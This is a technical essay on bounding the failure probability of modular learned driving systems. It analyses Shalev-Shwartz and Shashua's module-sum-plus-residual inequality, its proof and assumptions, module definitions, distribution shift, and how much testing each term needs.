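# Bounding a learned system's failure probability by module failures plus a residual

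## The claim and the terms it uses

Self-driving cars and other systems that learn their behaviour from data can do serious harm even if they rarely fail. Before release, a developer would like an upper bound on the failure probability, meaning a number that the true probability does not exceed. The developer can run the finished system and count failures, or measure how often each part fails and use those rates to bound the failure probability of the whole. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, who work at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance and self-driving systems, took the second approach in *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training* (2016). Their bound is built from the failure probabilities of the parts plus one more term, the probability that the system fails although every part did its job. They assumed that this last term is close to zero, and the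 bound is of little use if they were wrong.

Measuring a failure rate by counting failures is slow when failures are rare. US road crashes killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven in 2013. *Driving to Safety*, a report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, calculates that driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a single death to show with 95% confidence that their fatality rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years. Waymo, once Google's self-driving project, has now covered a comparable distance, according to the title of its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). But its cars drove those miles on public roads with nobody at the wheel, and a developer wants to know how safe its cars are before it allows that.

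### The highway example

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua use a simplified car that has to keep its lane on a highway and adapt its speed to other vehicles. The input is sensor data, such as a video stream and a radar signal. The output is two numbers, one for steering and one for accelerating or braking.

An end-to-end system does all of this with a single neural network. Engineers collect pairs of sensor inputs and correct commands, then train the network to produce the command from the input, without specifying any intermediate steps.

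The alternative, called semantic abstraction, splits the driving system into modules that each have a clear meaning. One module detects vehicles in the camera image, another detects them by radar, and a third fuses the two results. Other modules find the lanes, and others make driving decisions, such as following the car in front or being wary of a car on the right that may cut in. A low-level control module turns the decision into the two numbers. Each module may be learned or hand-written, whichever works better.

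They concede that the end-to-end approach has one advantage, which is that it needs no labelled examples for the intermediate steps. They object to the amount of data it needs for training and validation. Validation here means establishing from test data that a finished system's failure probability is below a target.

### Failures, modules and probabilities

All the probabilities in the argument are taken over an input distribution D, which describes the situations the car will meet, for example on all the trips a fleet makes in one city in a year. If the fleet moves to a snowier city, D changes, and every failure probability may change too.

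System failure, written h, is the event that the whole system does the wrong thing on an input, such as having a collision on a trip. A module failure is the event that a given module does not do its stated job, such as the camera detector missing a motorcycle. With k modules there are k such events, g₁ to gₖ. W is the event that none of them occurs, meaning all modules work. On such a trip, the detectors find every vehicle, the lane module finds every lane, and so on down to the control module, but the trip may still end in a collision.

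How often an accident counts as a module failure depends on how the modules' jobs are defined. The highway example defines them narrowly, such as detecting vehicles with the camera. For the bound itself, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua use much wider definitions, where g₁ is a failure of whatever prevents accidents with other vehicles and g₂ is a failure of whatever prevents hitting pedestrians. Almost any collision with another car is a module failure under the wide definitions, but not necessarily under the narrow ones.

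The bound uses three standard pieces of probability. A conditional probability, P(A | B), is the probability of A among the cases in which B happens; it equals P(A and B) divided by P(B). The probability of missing a vehicle given fog, for instance, looks only at foggy trips. The law of total probability puts such pieces back together:

P(h) = P(B) × P(h | B) + P(not B) × P(h | not B)

If B is fog, the overall collision rate is the rate on foggy trips times the share of trips that are foggy, plus the rate on clear trips times the share that are clear. The union bound is the rule that the probability of at least one of several events is no more than the sum of their probabilities. If the camera detector fails on 3 trips in a million and the lane module on 2, then at least one of them fails on at most 5 trips in a million, however the failures overlap.

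### The bound and its last term

In words, the system's failure probability is at most the sum of the module failure probabilities plus the probability that the system fails given that all modules work. In symbols:

P(h) ≤ P(g₁) + … + P(gₖ) + P(h | W)

The sum of the first k terms is the module sum. The last term is the residual, R. (The 2016 paper has a factor of 2 in front of the module sum and a condition that P(W) is at least one half; the inequality holds without either.)

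Suppose the modules' failure rates add up to 5 in a million and R is 1 in a million. The system then fails on at most 6 inputs in a million. Halving every module's failure rate lowers this bound to 3.5 in a million. But if R is 100 in a million, the bound is still 100 in a million even if no module ever fails.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua wanted a stronger guarantee than testing the whole system could give. If a system runs on m test examples without failing, we can conclude, roughly, that its failure probability is not much above 1/m. They wanted an upper bound "much smaller than 1/m" from the same m examples, which they held to be impossible for an end-to-end system. They tried to show that a module fails only when several errors coincide. For example, a collision with an undetected car requires both a missed detection and a vehicle in a dangerous position. Unusual vehicles appear far more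 often at the side of the road than directly ahead, so test data contain many opportunities to find detection errors. If the errors are close to independent, their probabilities multiply, and the product can be tiny even when each probability is large enough to measure with ordinary testing.

The multiplication does not reduce R, so the whole system's ceiling can fall below 1/m only if R is also below 1/m. The paper interprets failures with all modules working as "in a sense" cases "beyond our control", such as a tyre suddenly exploding, and states that "we assume that the probability of such events is close enough to zero." It gives no data to support this assumption and no argument beyond the example.

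R includes every failure that the modules' stated jobs do not cover. A burst tyre belongs in R if no module has the job of coping with it, but so do some failures that engineers can control. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a vehicle on fire on the road ahead, with the lane beside it free. The camera, radar and lane modules of the highway example could all report this scene correctly, and the car might then drive past the flames. Waymo's remedy is a vision-language model, a network that handles both images and text, which can prompt the car to turn round or take another route. Adding this model is a design change that lowers R.

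R differs from "residual risk", a similar term in safety standards. In ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, residual risk means "risk remaining after the deployment of safety measures", according to FAME's *Residual risk* (2024), an entry in an EU-funded glossary. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) grades its requirements so that manufacturers avoid "unreasonable residual risk". The draft UN regulation on automated driving asked for a structured argument that any residual risk lies below an "unreasonable risk" threshold, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), and UN News (2026) reported in June that manufacturers must demonstrate no unreasonable risk. This residual risk includes the harm from a detector that still misses vehicles after safety measures are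 in place. R excludes that harm because it covers only cases where the detector worked, so a car with poor detectors could have a large residual risk and an R close to zero.

### Modular and end-to-end driving

The debate over modular and end-to-end architectures predates the bound. In 1989, the road-following vehicle ALVINN already steered with a small neural network that took in camera and laser range-finder data and output a turn direction. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) reviews the objections raised to each approach since then. Engineers can trace a fault in a modular system to the module that caused it, but an early mistake, such as a misread traffic light, carries through to the planned path. Modules also discard information. For example, a detector that passes on a box and a label drops the rest of the scene. End-to-end systems avoid that loss, but they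 need large and varied training sets, and their decisions are hard to explain.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2023), both of Mobileye, concluded in *Are we on the edge of a “ChatGPT moment” for autonomous driving?* that the end-to-end approach is "neither necessary nor sufficient". They were writing for a general audience in September 2023, after Tesla had indicated that it would switch to a single network. They judged the approach on transparency, controllability and performance. Their example for transparency was a residential street lined with parked cars, where a child might run out. Driving slower is safer, but driving too slowly makes the car useless and holds everyone else up. They wanted society to have a say in that trade-off through regulation, and could not see how a regulator would impose it on one large network. On controllability, they wanted engineers to be able to fix a reproducible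 mistake immediately without making anything else worse, and cited evidence that GPT-4 had got worse as its makers tried to improve it. On performance, they thought an end-to-end system might reach a few hours between failures, with each further tenfold gain harder than the last.

Transparency and controllability concern who can inspect and repair a car, and have no direct bearing on R. The performance argument is closer to the 2016 paper, but its only evidence was the mistakes of language models at the time and one live demonstration by Elon Musk, in which Tesla's software went about an hour between failures. That evidence is thin, and Mobileye has a commercial interest in the argument because it sells the alternative.

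In *Autonomous decisions*, Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz (2024) repeated the claim from their 2016 paper that each subsystem needs exponentially less data than a single monolithic system would. They gave Mobileye's target with carmakers as 10 million hours of driving between failures, and used public data on critical interventions to put Tesla's software at about 10 hours. To show why more data might not close the gap quickly, they imagined a thousand rare situations, each with a one-in-a-billion chance per hour, and a million cars that each drive an hour a day. The fleet would meet one such situation a day on average. They estimated that finding and fixing 900 of the situations would take about three years, but on their own assumptions the expected time is over six years, because each fix makes the next encounter rarer. They added that nobody knows what the real tail of rare situations looks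 like. A modular car also has such a tail, made up of situations that fall outside every module's job.

The same essay concedes, as the 2016 paper did not, that building a car around a "sensing state", a model of the road users, lanes and obstacles nearby, introduces statistical bias, because the model may not be rich enough to reflect reality in full. This bias overlaps with R, although the essay does not draw the connection. If the right decision depends on something the sensing state cannot represent, the car can still go wrong when every module does its job. The essay argues that Waymo's record shows the bias of an engineered system to be small enough for a safe car. That is better support than an assumption, but it comes from another company's car, and a driving record does not separate R from the module sum.

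The two camps have since moved towards each other. Tesla replaced its hand-written driving rules with an end-to-end network during 2024, first in cities and then more generally at the end of September (Fortune, 2025). Its AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, has explained that modular code was easier to debug but that "codifying human values was really difficult" (Understanding AI, *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*). In August 2026 Waymo dismissed the many small detectors of its early years as "modular spaghetti" and recommended fewer, larger models, but rejected a single black box. In Waymo's cars, a separate layer checks every path the main model proposes against physical limits and traffic laws. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, told Axios that pure end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety bar at its scale (*Waymo says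 there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026). Axios named Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as developers of end-to-end systems, and noted that the industry-wide standards Waymo wants favour a company with its head start.

Other developers openly mix the approaches. NVIDIA runs a conventional safety system in parallel with an end-to-end system that handles the core driving. GM's *Compound AI* (2026) favours a structured middle path between modular pipelines and pure end-to-end learning, and Mobileye's *Compound AI* (2025) describes the company's products as a blend of end-to-end learning and purpose-built algorithms. The dispute is partly about terminology. According to Understanding AI, Dragomir Anguelov of Waymo has pointed out that "end-to-end" describes a way of training, and that a network with separate modules can be trained that way.

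A part can count as a module in the bound, however it was trained, if someone can state its job and check whether it did that job. Waymo's main model allows this in places. It outputs explicit objects and road layout, which engineers can compare with what was really there, and the checking layer has a job that one can write down. The model also passes learned vectors between components, and nobody has specified what a correct vector would be. A failure that arises there while every part with a stated job does that job counts towards R. In a system with no specified modules, the module sum is empty and R is the failure probability of the whole car.

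## Mathematical proof of the bound and the part each assumption plays

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua state their bound as Lemma 2. If P(W) is at least 1/2, meaning that all modules work on at least half of all inputs, then

P(h) ≤ 2 × [P(g₁) + … + P(gₖ)] + P(h | W)

The factor of 2 and the condition on P(W) both come from the paper's method of proof, and a shorter proof avoids them. Neither proof bounds R.

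### The proof of Lemma 2

The proof begins with module 1 alone and splits system failures by whether that module failed:

P(h) = P(g₁) × P(h | g₁) + P(not g₁) × P(h | not g₁)

This is the law of total probability. Dimitri Kececioglu's *Reliability Engineering Handbook, Volume 2* teaches the same equation as the Bayes' theorem method, in which an engineer splits the cases by whether one chosen unit is good or bad. With a diagram of how the units depend on one another, the engineer can calculate both conditional probabilities. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua have no such diagram for a learned driving system, so they put in the worst values. Neither P(h | g₁) nor P(not g₁) can exceed 1, and replacing both by 1 gives

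P(h) ≤ P(g₁) + P(h | not g₁)

The last term is again a failure probability for the whole system, but only over the inputs on which module 1 works. The same step, applied to module 2 within those inputs, gives

P(h | not g₁) ≤ P(g₂ | not g₁) + P(h | neither g₁ nor g₂)

After k rounds the conditions have piled up until the last term is the probability of system failure given that no module failed, which is R:

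P(h) ≤ P(g₁) + P(g₂ | not g₁) + … + P(gₖ | modules 1 to k−1 work) + R

A developer who tests module 2 on a random sample of inputs learns P(g₂), not P(g₂ | not g₁), so the proof still has to replace the conditional probabilities with unconditional ones. It uses the inequality P(A | B) ≤ P(A) / P(B), which holds because A and B together cannot be more probable than A alone. For each module, B is the event that all the earlier modules work. That event happens whenever W happens, so its probability is at least P(W), which is at least 1/2 by assumption. Each conditional term is therefore at most 2 × P(gⱼ), and the lemma follows.

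The factor of 2 is 1/P(W) when P(W) takes its lowest permitted value, 1/2. If all modules work on 99.999% of inputs, the same argument gives a factor of about 1.00001.

### The direct bound

The doubling is avoidable because it comes from replacing P(not g₁) with 1 in the first step of the proof. If we keep P(not g₁), the next term is P(not g₁) × P(g₂ | not g₁), which is the probability that module 2 fails and module 1 does not. This is at most P(g₂), so the bound needs no division and no factor of 2.

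It is simpler still to split the system failures once, by whether any module failed:

P(h) = P(h and not W) + P(h and W)

The probability of h and not W is at most P(not W), the probability that at least one module fails, and by the union bound that is at most the module sum. The probability of h and W equals P(W) × R, which is at most R. Adding the two gives the direct bound:

P(h) ≤ module sum + R

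The 2016 paper does not contain this version. This version assumes only that P(W) is above zero, since otherwise R would be a probability conditional on an event that never happens.

Lemma 2 does not need its condition either. If P(W) is below 1/2, then on more than half of all inputs at least one module fails, so the module sum is above 1/2 and twice the sum is above 1. No probability exceeds 1, so the inequality still holds, but it gives no information in this case.

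Adding up the failure probabilities of parts is common in engineering, often for systems in which R is zero by definition. *Determination of Bond Wire Failure Probabilities in Microelectronic Packages* (2016) considers a chip package that fails if any of its thin internal wires exceeds a critical temperature. Several wires can fail at once, so the sum of their failure probabilities is an upper bound on the package's failure probability. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, study chains of AI agents, each with a written contract for its behaviour, and count a chain as successful exactly when every agent meets its contract. In both cases "all parts work" and "the system works" are the same event. For a car trip, R is not zero by definition, because whether the car collides depends on what happens on the road and can't be determined by inspecting the modules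 alone.

*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) applies the union bound to systems with learned components. If one component meets its contract with probability at least p₁ and another with probability at least p₂, the tool computes a lower bound of p₁ + p₂ − 1 on the probability that both do. For 0.99 and 0.98 the bound is 0.97, so failure rates of up to 1% and 2% add up to at most 3%. This covers only the sum of module failures. Showing that the whole system is safe when both contracts hold, for example that a car does not crash, requires a separate argument.

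The closest published relative of the direct bound is a safety argument for an automated car's perception, given by Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) in *The missing link*. They list hazardous misperception patterns, each of which pairs a driving scenario with the perception errors that would cause a crash in it. In one, the car is waiting to turn left and fails to see an oncoming vehicle. They bound the crash probability by the sum of the bounds for the listed patterns plus a residual for crashes that match no pattern, without a factor of 2. They choose patterns that do not overlap so that the terms add, although the sum would still be an upper bound if the patterns overlapped.

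Their residual, however, is the probability that a crash happens *and* no pattern matches, whereas R is conditional on W. This makes almost no difference when the modules are good, because P(W) is then close to 1. The larger difference is in which crashes are counted. Their residual includes crashes in which perception went wrong in a way nobody had listed. They also assume that every other component operates as designed and count only crashes that result from misperception, so a crash caused by a burst tyre is in neither their patterns nor their residual.

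### Three assumptions about W and R

The 2016 paper makes three different assumptions around the lemma. Before stating it, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua write that they rely only on a "very mild assumption", that the system fails with probability at most 1/2 when all its modules work (R ≤ 1/2). The lemma itself instead assumes P(W) ≥ 1/2. Their conclusion from the lemma, that the whole system's failure probability can be far below anything direct testing could show, requires R to be close to zero.

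The proof never uses R ≤ 1/2. The sentence may be a slip for the condition on P(W), since the two look alike, but neither implies the other:

- Suppose P(W) = 0.99 and R = 0.9. The lemma's condition holds and R ≤ 1/2 does not. The modules are decent, and the system still fails on between 89.1% and 90.1% of inputs.
- Suppose P(W) = 0.1 and R = 0. Now R ≤ 1/2 holds and the lemma's condition does not. The system never fails when all its modules work, but that happens on only a tenth of inputs, and its failure probability could be anything from 0 to 0.9.

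Assuming both conditions would not help much, because a car with P(W) = 0.99 and R = 0.4 satisfies them and still crashes on about two trips in five.

So the guarantee depends on R being close to zero, and the better the modules are, the smaller R has to be before anyone can neglect it. In the paper's illustration, three nearly independent errors, each with a probability of about one in a million, give a module failure probability of about 10⁻¹⁸. If the modules were that reliable, an R of one in a billion would be some 750 million times larger than such a module's term, and the bound would be almost entirely R.

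*Safe AI* (2022) makes the same assumption in a different form. It calls a perception unit "faulty" if the unit misses its safety specification, and uses "failure" only for the whole system acting unsafely. It then assumes that a faulty perception unit is the only possible cause of failure, so the probability of a fault given a failure is 1. This means that no failure happens while the perception unit meets its specification, so R is zero. The assumption is at least explicit, and *Safe AI* offers its calculation as a short illustration of a method.

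That formulation uses a share of failures, which people can easily confuse with R. Write s for the share of system failures that happen while all modules work, P(W | h). The remaining failures all involve a module failure, so P(h) × (1 − s) is at most the module sum, and therefore

P(h) ≤ module sum / (1 − s)

If the module sum is 10 in a million, the ceiling is about 10.06 in a million when s is 0.6% and 100 in a million when s is 90%.

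The US road safety agency NHTSA has a catalogue of pre-crash situations that covers 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes. Salay and colleagues suggest that the remaining 0.6% could serve as a basis for their residual, provided that data on human drivers carry over to automated cars and that reported crashes are the ones that matter. Since their residual is a probability of crashing, rather than a share of crashes, one would first have to multiply the 0.6% by a crash rate.

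Such a share also may not carry over from one fleet to another, because a share that is small in today's crashes could be large in the crashes of a much safer car. Suppose a fleet has 10 crashes per million trips that involve a module failure and 0.06 that do not, so that s is 0.6%. If engineers then eliminate nine tenths of the module-related crashes and change nothing else, s rises to 5.7%.

### The floor under the failure probability

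R also gives a lower bound. The system fails at least as often as it fails with all modules working, so

P(h) ≥ P(W) × R

As the modules improve, P(W) approaches 1 and this floor approaches R. If R stays fixed, improving the modules cannot bring the system's failure probability much below R.

Improving a module can change R, because R is an average over the inputs on which all modules work, and better modules enlarge that set. Suppose 1% of trips are foggy, the vehicle detector fails on every foggy trip, and no module fails otherwise. The car collides on 1 in a million clear trips, so R is 1 in a million. Engineers then fit a detector that works in fog, but the car drives slightly too fast for the wet road and collides on 200 in a million foggy trips. All modules now work on all trips, so R triples to 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 200, or about 3 in a million. Yet the car drives no worse in clear weather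 and is very probably safer in fog than it was with the old detector.

A developer who has measured a small R, or argued for one, therefore has to do so again after the modules change. Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981) argue more generally in *Fault Tree Handbook*, a manual for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, that a system whose parts change is a new system and needs a new analysis. Their example is a four-engine aircraft that lands quite differently after losing one engine.

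### How loose the ceiling can be

Between the floor and the ceiling lies the exact value:

P(h) = P(not W) × P(h | not W) + P(W) × R

The direct bound replaces P(not W) with the module sum, which ignores overlap between module failures. It also replaces P(h | not W) with 1, which treats every module failure as a disaster.

The sum of the modules' failure probabilities overstates the probability that at least one fails most when modules tend to fail on the same inputs. Bhardwaj and colleagues give the exact limits when only each module's failure probability is known. In terms of failures, the probability that at least one module fails is no lower than the failure probability of the worst module and no higher than the sum (or 1, if the sum is larger), and either extreme can occur. For k equally unreliable modules, the sum can be up to k times too high.

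They also measured the overlap in a preregistered evaluation of 18,000 missions, in which one AI agent handed work to another. When both agents ran the same language model, they failed together on 90% of the missions on which either failed. Every 100 missions with at least one failure therefore included 190 individual failures, so the sum was almost twice the true probability that at least one agent failed. Giving the second agent a different model reduced the association significantly. The overlap only makes the module sum more conservative, but it is dangerous to multiply the two error probabilities as if the errors were independent, because the product is then too low.

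A developer can recover some of the lost precision by recording which modules fail together. Bhardwaj and colleagues used the success rates of single stages and pairs of stages in a four-stage chain to guarantee that all four succeed on at least 24.6% of missions. Adding the rates for groups of three raised the guarantee to 41.2%. The bound that simply sums failure rates is meant for modules that rarely fail. If four modules each succeed 75% of the time, their failure rates add up to 1, so the guaranteed success rate is zero.

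Harmless failures are probably the larger source of slack in the bound for a car. A detector that misses a distant vehicle has failed, but usually without causing harm. In the highway example, the radar may also detect what the camera missed. Salay and colleagues account for this by multiplying three numbers for each pattern: how often the scenario arises, how often the misperception then occurs, and how often a crash follows. They suggest estimating the last number by injecting misperceptions into simulated drives and counting the crashes. In their case study they set it to 1, which is safe but makes the ceiling higher than necessary. The direct bound can be refined in the same way, by multiplying each P(gᵢ) by P(h | gᵢ).

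### A worked example

Suppose three modules fail on 2, 3 and 5 inputs in a million. These rates add up to 10 in a million, so P(W) is at least 0.99999. R is either 10⁻⁸ (0.01 in a million) or 10⁻⁴ (100 in a million). The lower half of the table shows the same system after engineers have cut every module's failure rate by a factor of ten. All figures in the table are failures per million inputs.

| Module sum | R | Ceiling from Lemma 2 | Direct ceiling | Floor |
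|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 20.01 | 10.01 | just under 0.01 |
| 10 | 100 | 120 | 110 | just under 100 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 2.01 | 1.01 | just under 0.01 |
| 1 | 100 | 102 | 101 | just under 100 |

With the small R, the factor of 2 doubles the ceiling, and making the modules ten times better cuts the direct ceiling by about 90%. The ceiling is about a thousand times the floor, and where the true failure probability lies between them depends on the slack. If the three modules' failures overlapped as much as their rates allow, at least one module would fail on only 5 inputs in a million. If instead only one in a hundred of each module's failures led to a collision, the ceiling would drop from 10.01 to 0.11.

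With the large R, the system fails on between 100 and 110 inputs in a million, regardless of the overlap. The factor of 2 adds less than a tenth to the ceiling, and the tenfold improvement in the modules lowers it by only 8%. A developer who measured the modules carefully but assumed R was zero would report a ceiling of 10 in a million for a system that fails at least ten times as often.

### What counts as a module that works

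The wording of each module's job can move a collision from one term of the bound to another. Vesely and colleagues give an example from one of the first battles of the American Civil War. General Beauregard sent an officer a message, then an amended message, then a further amendment, each by a different mounted messenger. All three messengers arrived, but in the wrong order, which hurt the progress of the battle. If a messenger's job is to deliver the message, every module worked and the damage counts toward R. If the job is to deliver the messages in the order they were sent, a module failed. But no messenger could have met that requirement alone, and no test of a single messenger would have revealed the problem. Vesely and colleagues conclude that the definition of a fault has to specify both the undesirable state and when it is undesirable.

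At one extreme, a developer can define a module's job by the outcome. If the car has a single module whose job is to prevent collisions, then every collision is a module failure, R is zero, and the bound becomes P(h) ≤ P(h). This bound is tight, but the only way to measure the module's failure rate is to drive the whole car and count collisions, which the modular argument was supposed to avoid.

At the other extreme, engineers can check a specification on a single part. Salay and colleagues quote an example from earlier work on pedestrian detection, in which the detector should place pedestrians within 50 cm of their actual position. Anyone with accurately labelled images can test this without a car. We can compare the outcome definition with two tolerances for the detector, using invented figures that are again per million trips. Suppose a car hits a pedestrian on 12 trips in a million.

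| Definition of a module failure | Module failures | Collisions with the module working (R) | Direct ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any collision | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Position wrong by more than 50 cm | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| Position wrong by more than 20 cm | 60 | 3 | 63 |

Every row describes the same car and the same 12 collisions. Tightening the tolerance from 50 to 20 cm removes five collisions from R and adds 45 module failures that led to no collision. The three collisions that remain in R may have nothing to do with position. For example, the car may have wrongly predicted that a pedestrian would wait, and no detector tolerance would remove such a collision from R.

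Salay and colleagues look for definitions between these extremes. They count a missed vehicle only if it matters in a given scenario, for example a miss within 20 metres of the car, or such misses in at least 30% of the moments of a drive. Such a definition leaves out many harmless errors and can still be tested on recorded images, one frame at a time. However, each scenario then needs an additional claim that misperception causes no crash when the listed misperceptions are absent. They would support this claim with engineering analysis and random simulated drives.

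*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) explicitly lets the designer choose the tolerance. A robot estimates its position from camera images, and the estimate counts as reliable when its error is within the chosen limits. The controller must keep the robot safe for every error within those limits. Wide limits make the robot move cautiously all the time, while narrow limits make it abandon its task more often for a fallback plan, such as landing if it is a drone. Keeping the residual small therefore means accepting either worse ordinary performance or more interruptions.

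The 2016 paper changes its definition of g₁ partway through the argument. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua first define g₁ as a failure to prevent accidents with other vehicles. To show that P(g₁) is tiny, they then use a product that combines a missed detection with a dangerous position, which covers only vehicles that the car did not detect. If a car detects a stationary lorry ahead but brakes too late, g₁ has occurred under the first definition, and the product underestimates P(g₁). The product is right if g₁ means a missed vehicle in a dangerous position, but the late braking then belongs to R, even though it is hardly "beyond our control" like an exploding tyre.

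The paper's conclusion depends on using the outcome definition to make a small R plausible and, at the same time, the narrower definition to make the module terms measurable. One could address this gap by adding a module for the braking response, with its own failure probability, and others for predicting what road users will do and for choosing a speed. Each addition moves part of R into a new term that someone has to measure. The argument that test data contain many chances to find errors was about detecting vehicles, and it does not automatically extend to these other tasks. Vesely and colleagues advise analysts who want a numerical estimate to stop dividing a system at the level where they can obtain data on component failures. This is sensible, but it means that the availability of data partly determines what ends up in R.

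### Errors that lie outside the equation

The inequality is a theorem about true probabilities under one input distribution D. A developer can still badly misjudge how often a car will fail on the road, either because the car's inputs no longer follow D or because the estimates put into the inequality are wrong. R includes neither error, since it is only the probability under D that the system fails while all modules work.

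Sinha and colleagues show that a change of distribution can cause failure abruptly. They simulated an aircraft that taxis down a runway and steers using estimates from a neural network trained only on images from clear mornings. In each of 20 runs, the weather was clear for the first 20 seconds and the estimates were good enough. When it began to rain, the estimates deteriorated immediately, and the aircraft ran off the runway every time. A module failure rate measured on clear mornings would have been accurate for those conditions but would not have applied in the rain.

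The bound can include a term for such changes. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. The failure probability under a new distribution D′ is at most the failure probability under D plus the distance between D and D′. Sinha and colleagues include a term of this kind in the safety guarantee for their robot, and note that nobody can bound it tightly without further assumptions. Even a small change can make the term large. Suppose a fleet moves from a city without snow to one where one trip in a thousand is snowy and everything else is the same. The distance is 0.001, or 1,000 in a million, so the ceiling in the worked example would rise from 10.01 to 1,010.01 in a million. This is the worst case, in which the car fails on every snowy trip, but without data from snow there is no basis for a lower ceiling.

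The distribution can change even when the city stays the same. Sinha and colleagues point out that the situations a robot meets depend partly on its own controller, so data collected with one controller may not represent what happens with another. For example, a car that brakes earlier after an update will meet different traffic behind it. Bhardwaj and colleagues accordingly limit each reliability certificate to one mix of missions, one set of model versions and one arrangement of agents, and it does not transfer if any of these changes.

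Some of the uncertainty in the bound's numbers is sampling error, which a confidence level can express. Vin and colleagues' tool attaches a confidence to each component's result and multiplies these confidences together, assuming that the pieces of evidence are independent. Three module terms and R, each at 99% confidence, would give a combined confidence of about 96%. The tool also accepts numbers that nobody has tested. In their emergency-braking example, Vin and colleagues assume that full braking slows the car by the required amount with a probability of at least 99%, because outside testing could establish this. The tool records the source of each number, so a reader can find the assumption.

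More data does not always correct a wrong estimate. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove this for a common method of estimating how often all parts work, which fits a standard statistical model to the success rates of single parts and pairs. In their example, three parts each succeed 60% of the time, and each pair succeeds together 46.5% of the time. The fitted model puts the probability that all three succeed at 39.2%, but another pattern of failures with exactly the same single and pair rates gives 33.0%. If the actual failures follow that pattern, more data of the same kind narrows the confidence interval around 39.2% until it almost certainly excludes the true value.

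The direct bound needs no model of how module failures coincide, so the module sum does not depend on assumptions about it. The residual R, however, needs a measurement or a proof. An assumed value has no confidence interval, and any underestimate of R makes the bound too low by the same amount.

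## Statistical theory on how much testing each term needs

A developer who wants to measure R instead of assuming it needs to know how many test trips that takes. The 2016 paper bases its case for modules on such counts. It shows that the module terms can be bounded with very little testing, under an independence assumption that is hard to check. This result doesn't reduce the testing needed for R, which takes as many trips to measure as the failure probability of the whole car.

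### Testing the whole system

Suppose a regulator accepts a car only if it fails on at most a fraction ε of trips. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua ask how many test trips it takes to tell a car that fails with probability ε from one that fails twice as often. The worse car fails about once in 1/(2ε) trips, so a much shorter test will probably produce no failures from either. With ε = 10⁻⁸ and ten million test trips, the acceptable car has a 90% chance of a clean record and the unacceptable one 82%, so a clean record barely helps the regulator tell them apart. The test needs at least on the order of 1/ε trips, however the car is built. Keeping the risk of a wrong verdict below 5% for both cars takes more than 10/ε trips.

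The regulator can settle for confidence that the failure probability is at most ε. A car that fails with probability ε on each trip completes n trips without failing with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−εn). This drops to 5% when n is about 3/ε, so 3/ε trips without a failure give 95% confidence. Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million miles comes from this rule. A car is likely to pass such a test only if its failure probability is far below ε. A car with failure probability ε/2 fails at least once in 78% of such tests, and a car with failure probability ε/10 does so in about a quarter of them.

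In the later Mobileye paper *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua put the risk of a fatal accident at one in a million per hour of human driving. They thought society would want machines to be a thousand times safer, which means a billion hours of testing, or 30 billion miles at 30 miles an hour. The rule above would triple that for 95% confidence. They added that changing a single line of the planning software means repeating the testing, because nobody can know whether the change introduced a new failure.

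In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a flight computer allowed one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. Its mean time to failure is about 10¹⁰ hours, so testing one copy would take over a million years, on average, to produce a failure. With ten thousand copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years.

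Repairing faults as they appear and extrapolating the improvement does not close the gap. Butler and Finelli fitted a standard trend line to failure data from six programs. For the first program, the trend implied that engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reports the same diminishing returns in a command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated mean time to failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so the remaining faults are harder to find, and fixing them improves reliability less.

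### How a module term can fall below 1/m

A single module faces the same arithmetic if a tester simply counts its failures. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua avoid it by treating a module failure as several errors that happen together. In their example of a missed vehicle (z₁) in a dangerous position (z₂), the probability of both is exactly

P(g) = P(z₂) × P(z₁ | z₂)

They then assume that the detector is no more likely to miss a dangerously placed vehicle than any other, so P(z₁ | z₂) ≤ P(z₁). They argue that vehicles in dangerous positions are close, and therefore easier to see, and are also less likely to be of an unusual kind. This assumption lets the tester use every vehicle in every image to estimate the miss rate.

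The general version is approximate independence. An error z₁ is c-approximately independent of z₂ if

P(z₁ | z₂) ≤ c × P(z₁)

With c = 1, the second error does not make the first more likely, and with c = 2 it may double the probability. If a module failure requires T errors at once, and each error is c-approximately independent of the ones before it, then

P(g) ≤ c^T × P(z₁) × … × P(z_T)

The paper's illustration uses three errors, each with a probability of 10⁻⁶, and a c of 1.1. The product is (1.1 × 10⁻⁶)³, or about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁸. Confirming this figure by counting module failures would take more than 2 × 10¹⁸ trials.

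Nobody knows the error probabilities exactly, so the paper needs a way to bound them from data. Its Lemma 1 covers a single error. If the error occurs in a fraction p̂ of m random examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ its true probability p satisfies

p ≤ p̂ + √(2p̂ × ln(1/δ) / m) + 4 × ln(1/δ) / m

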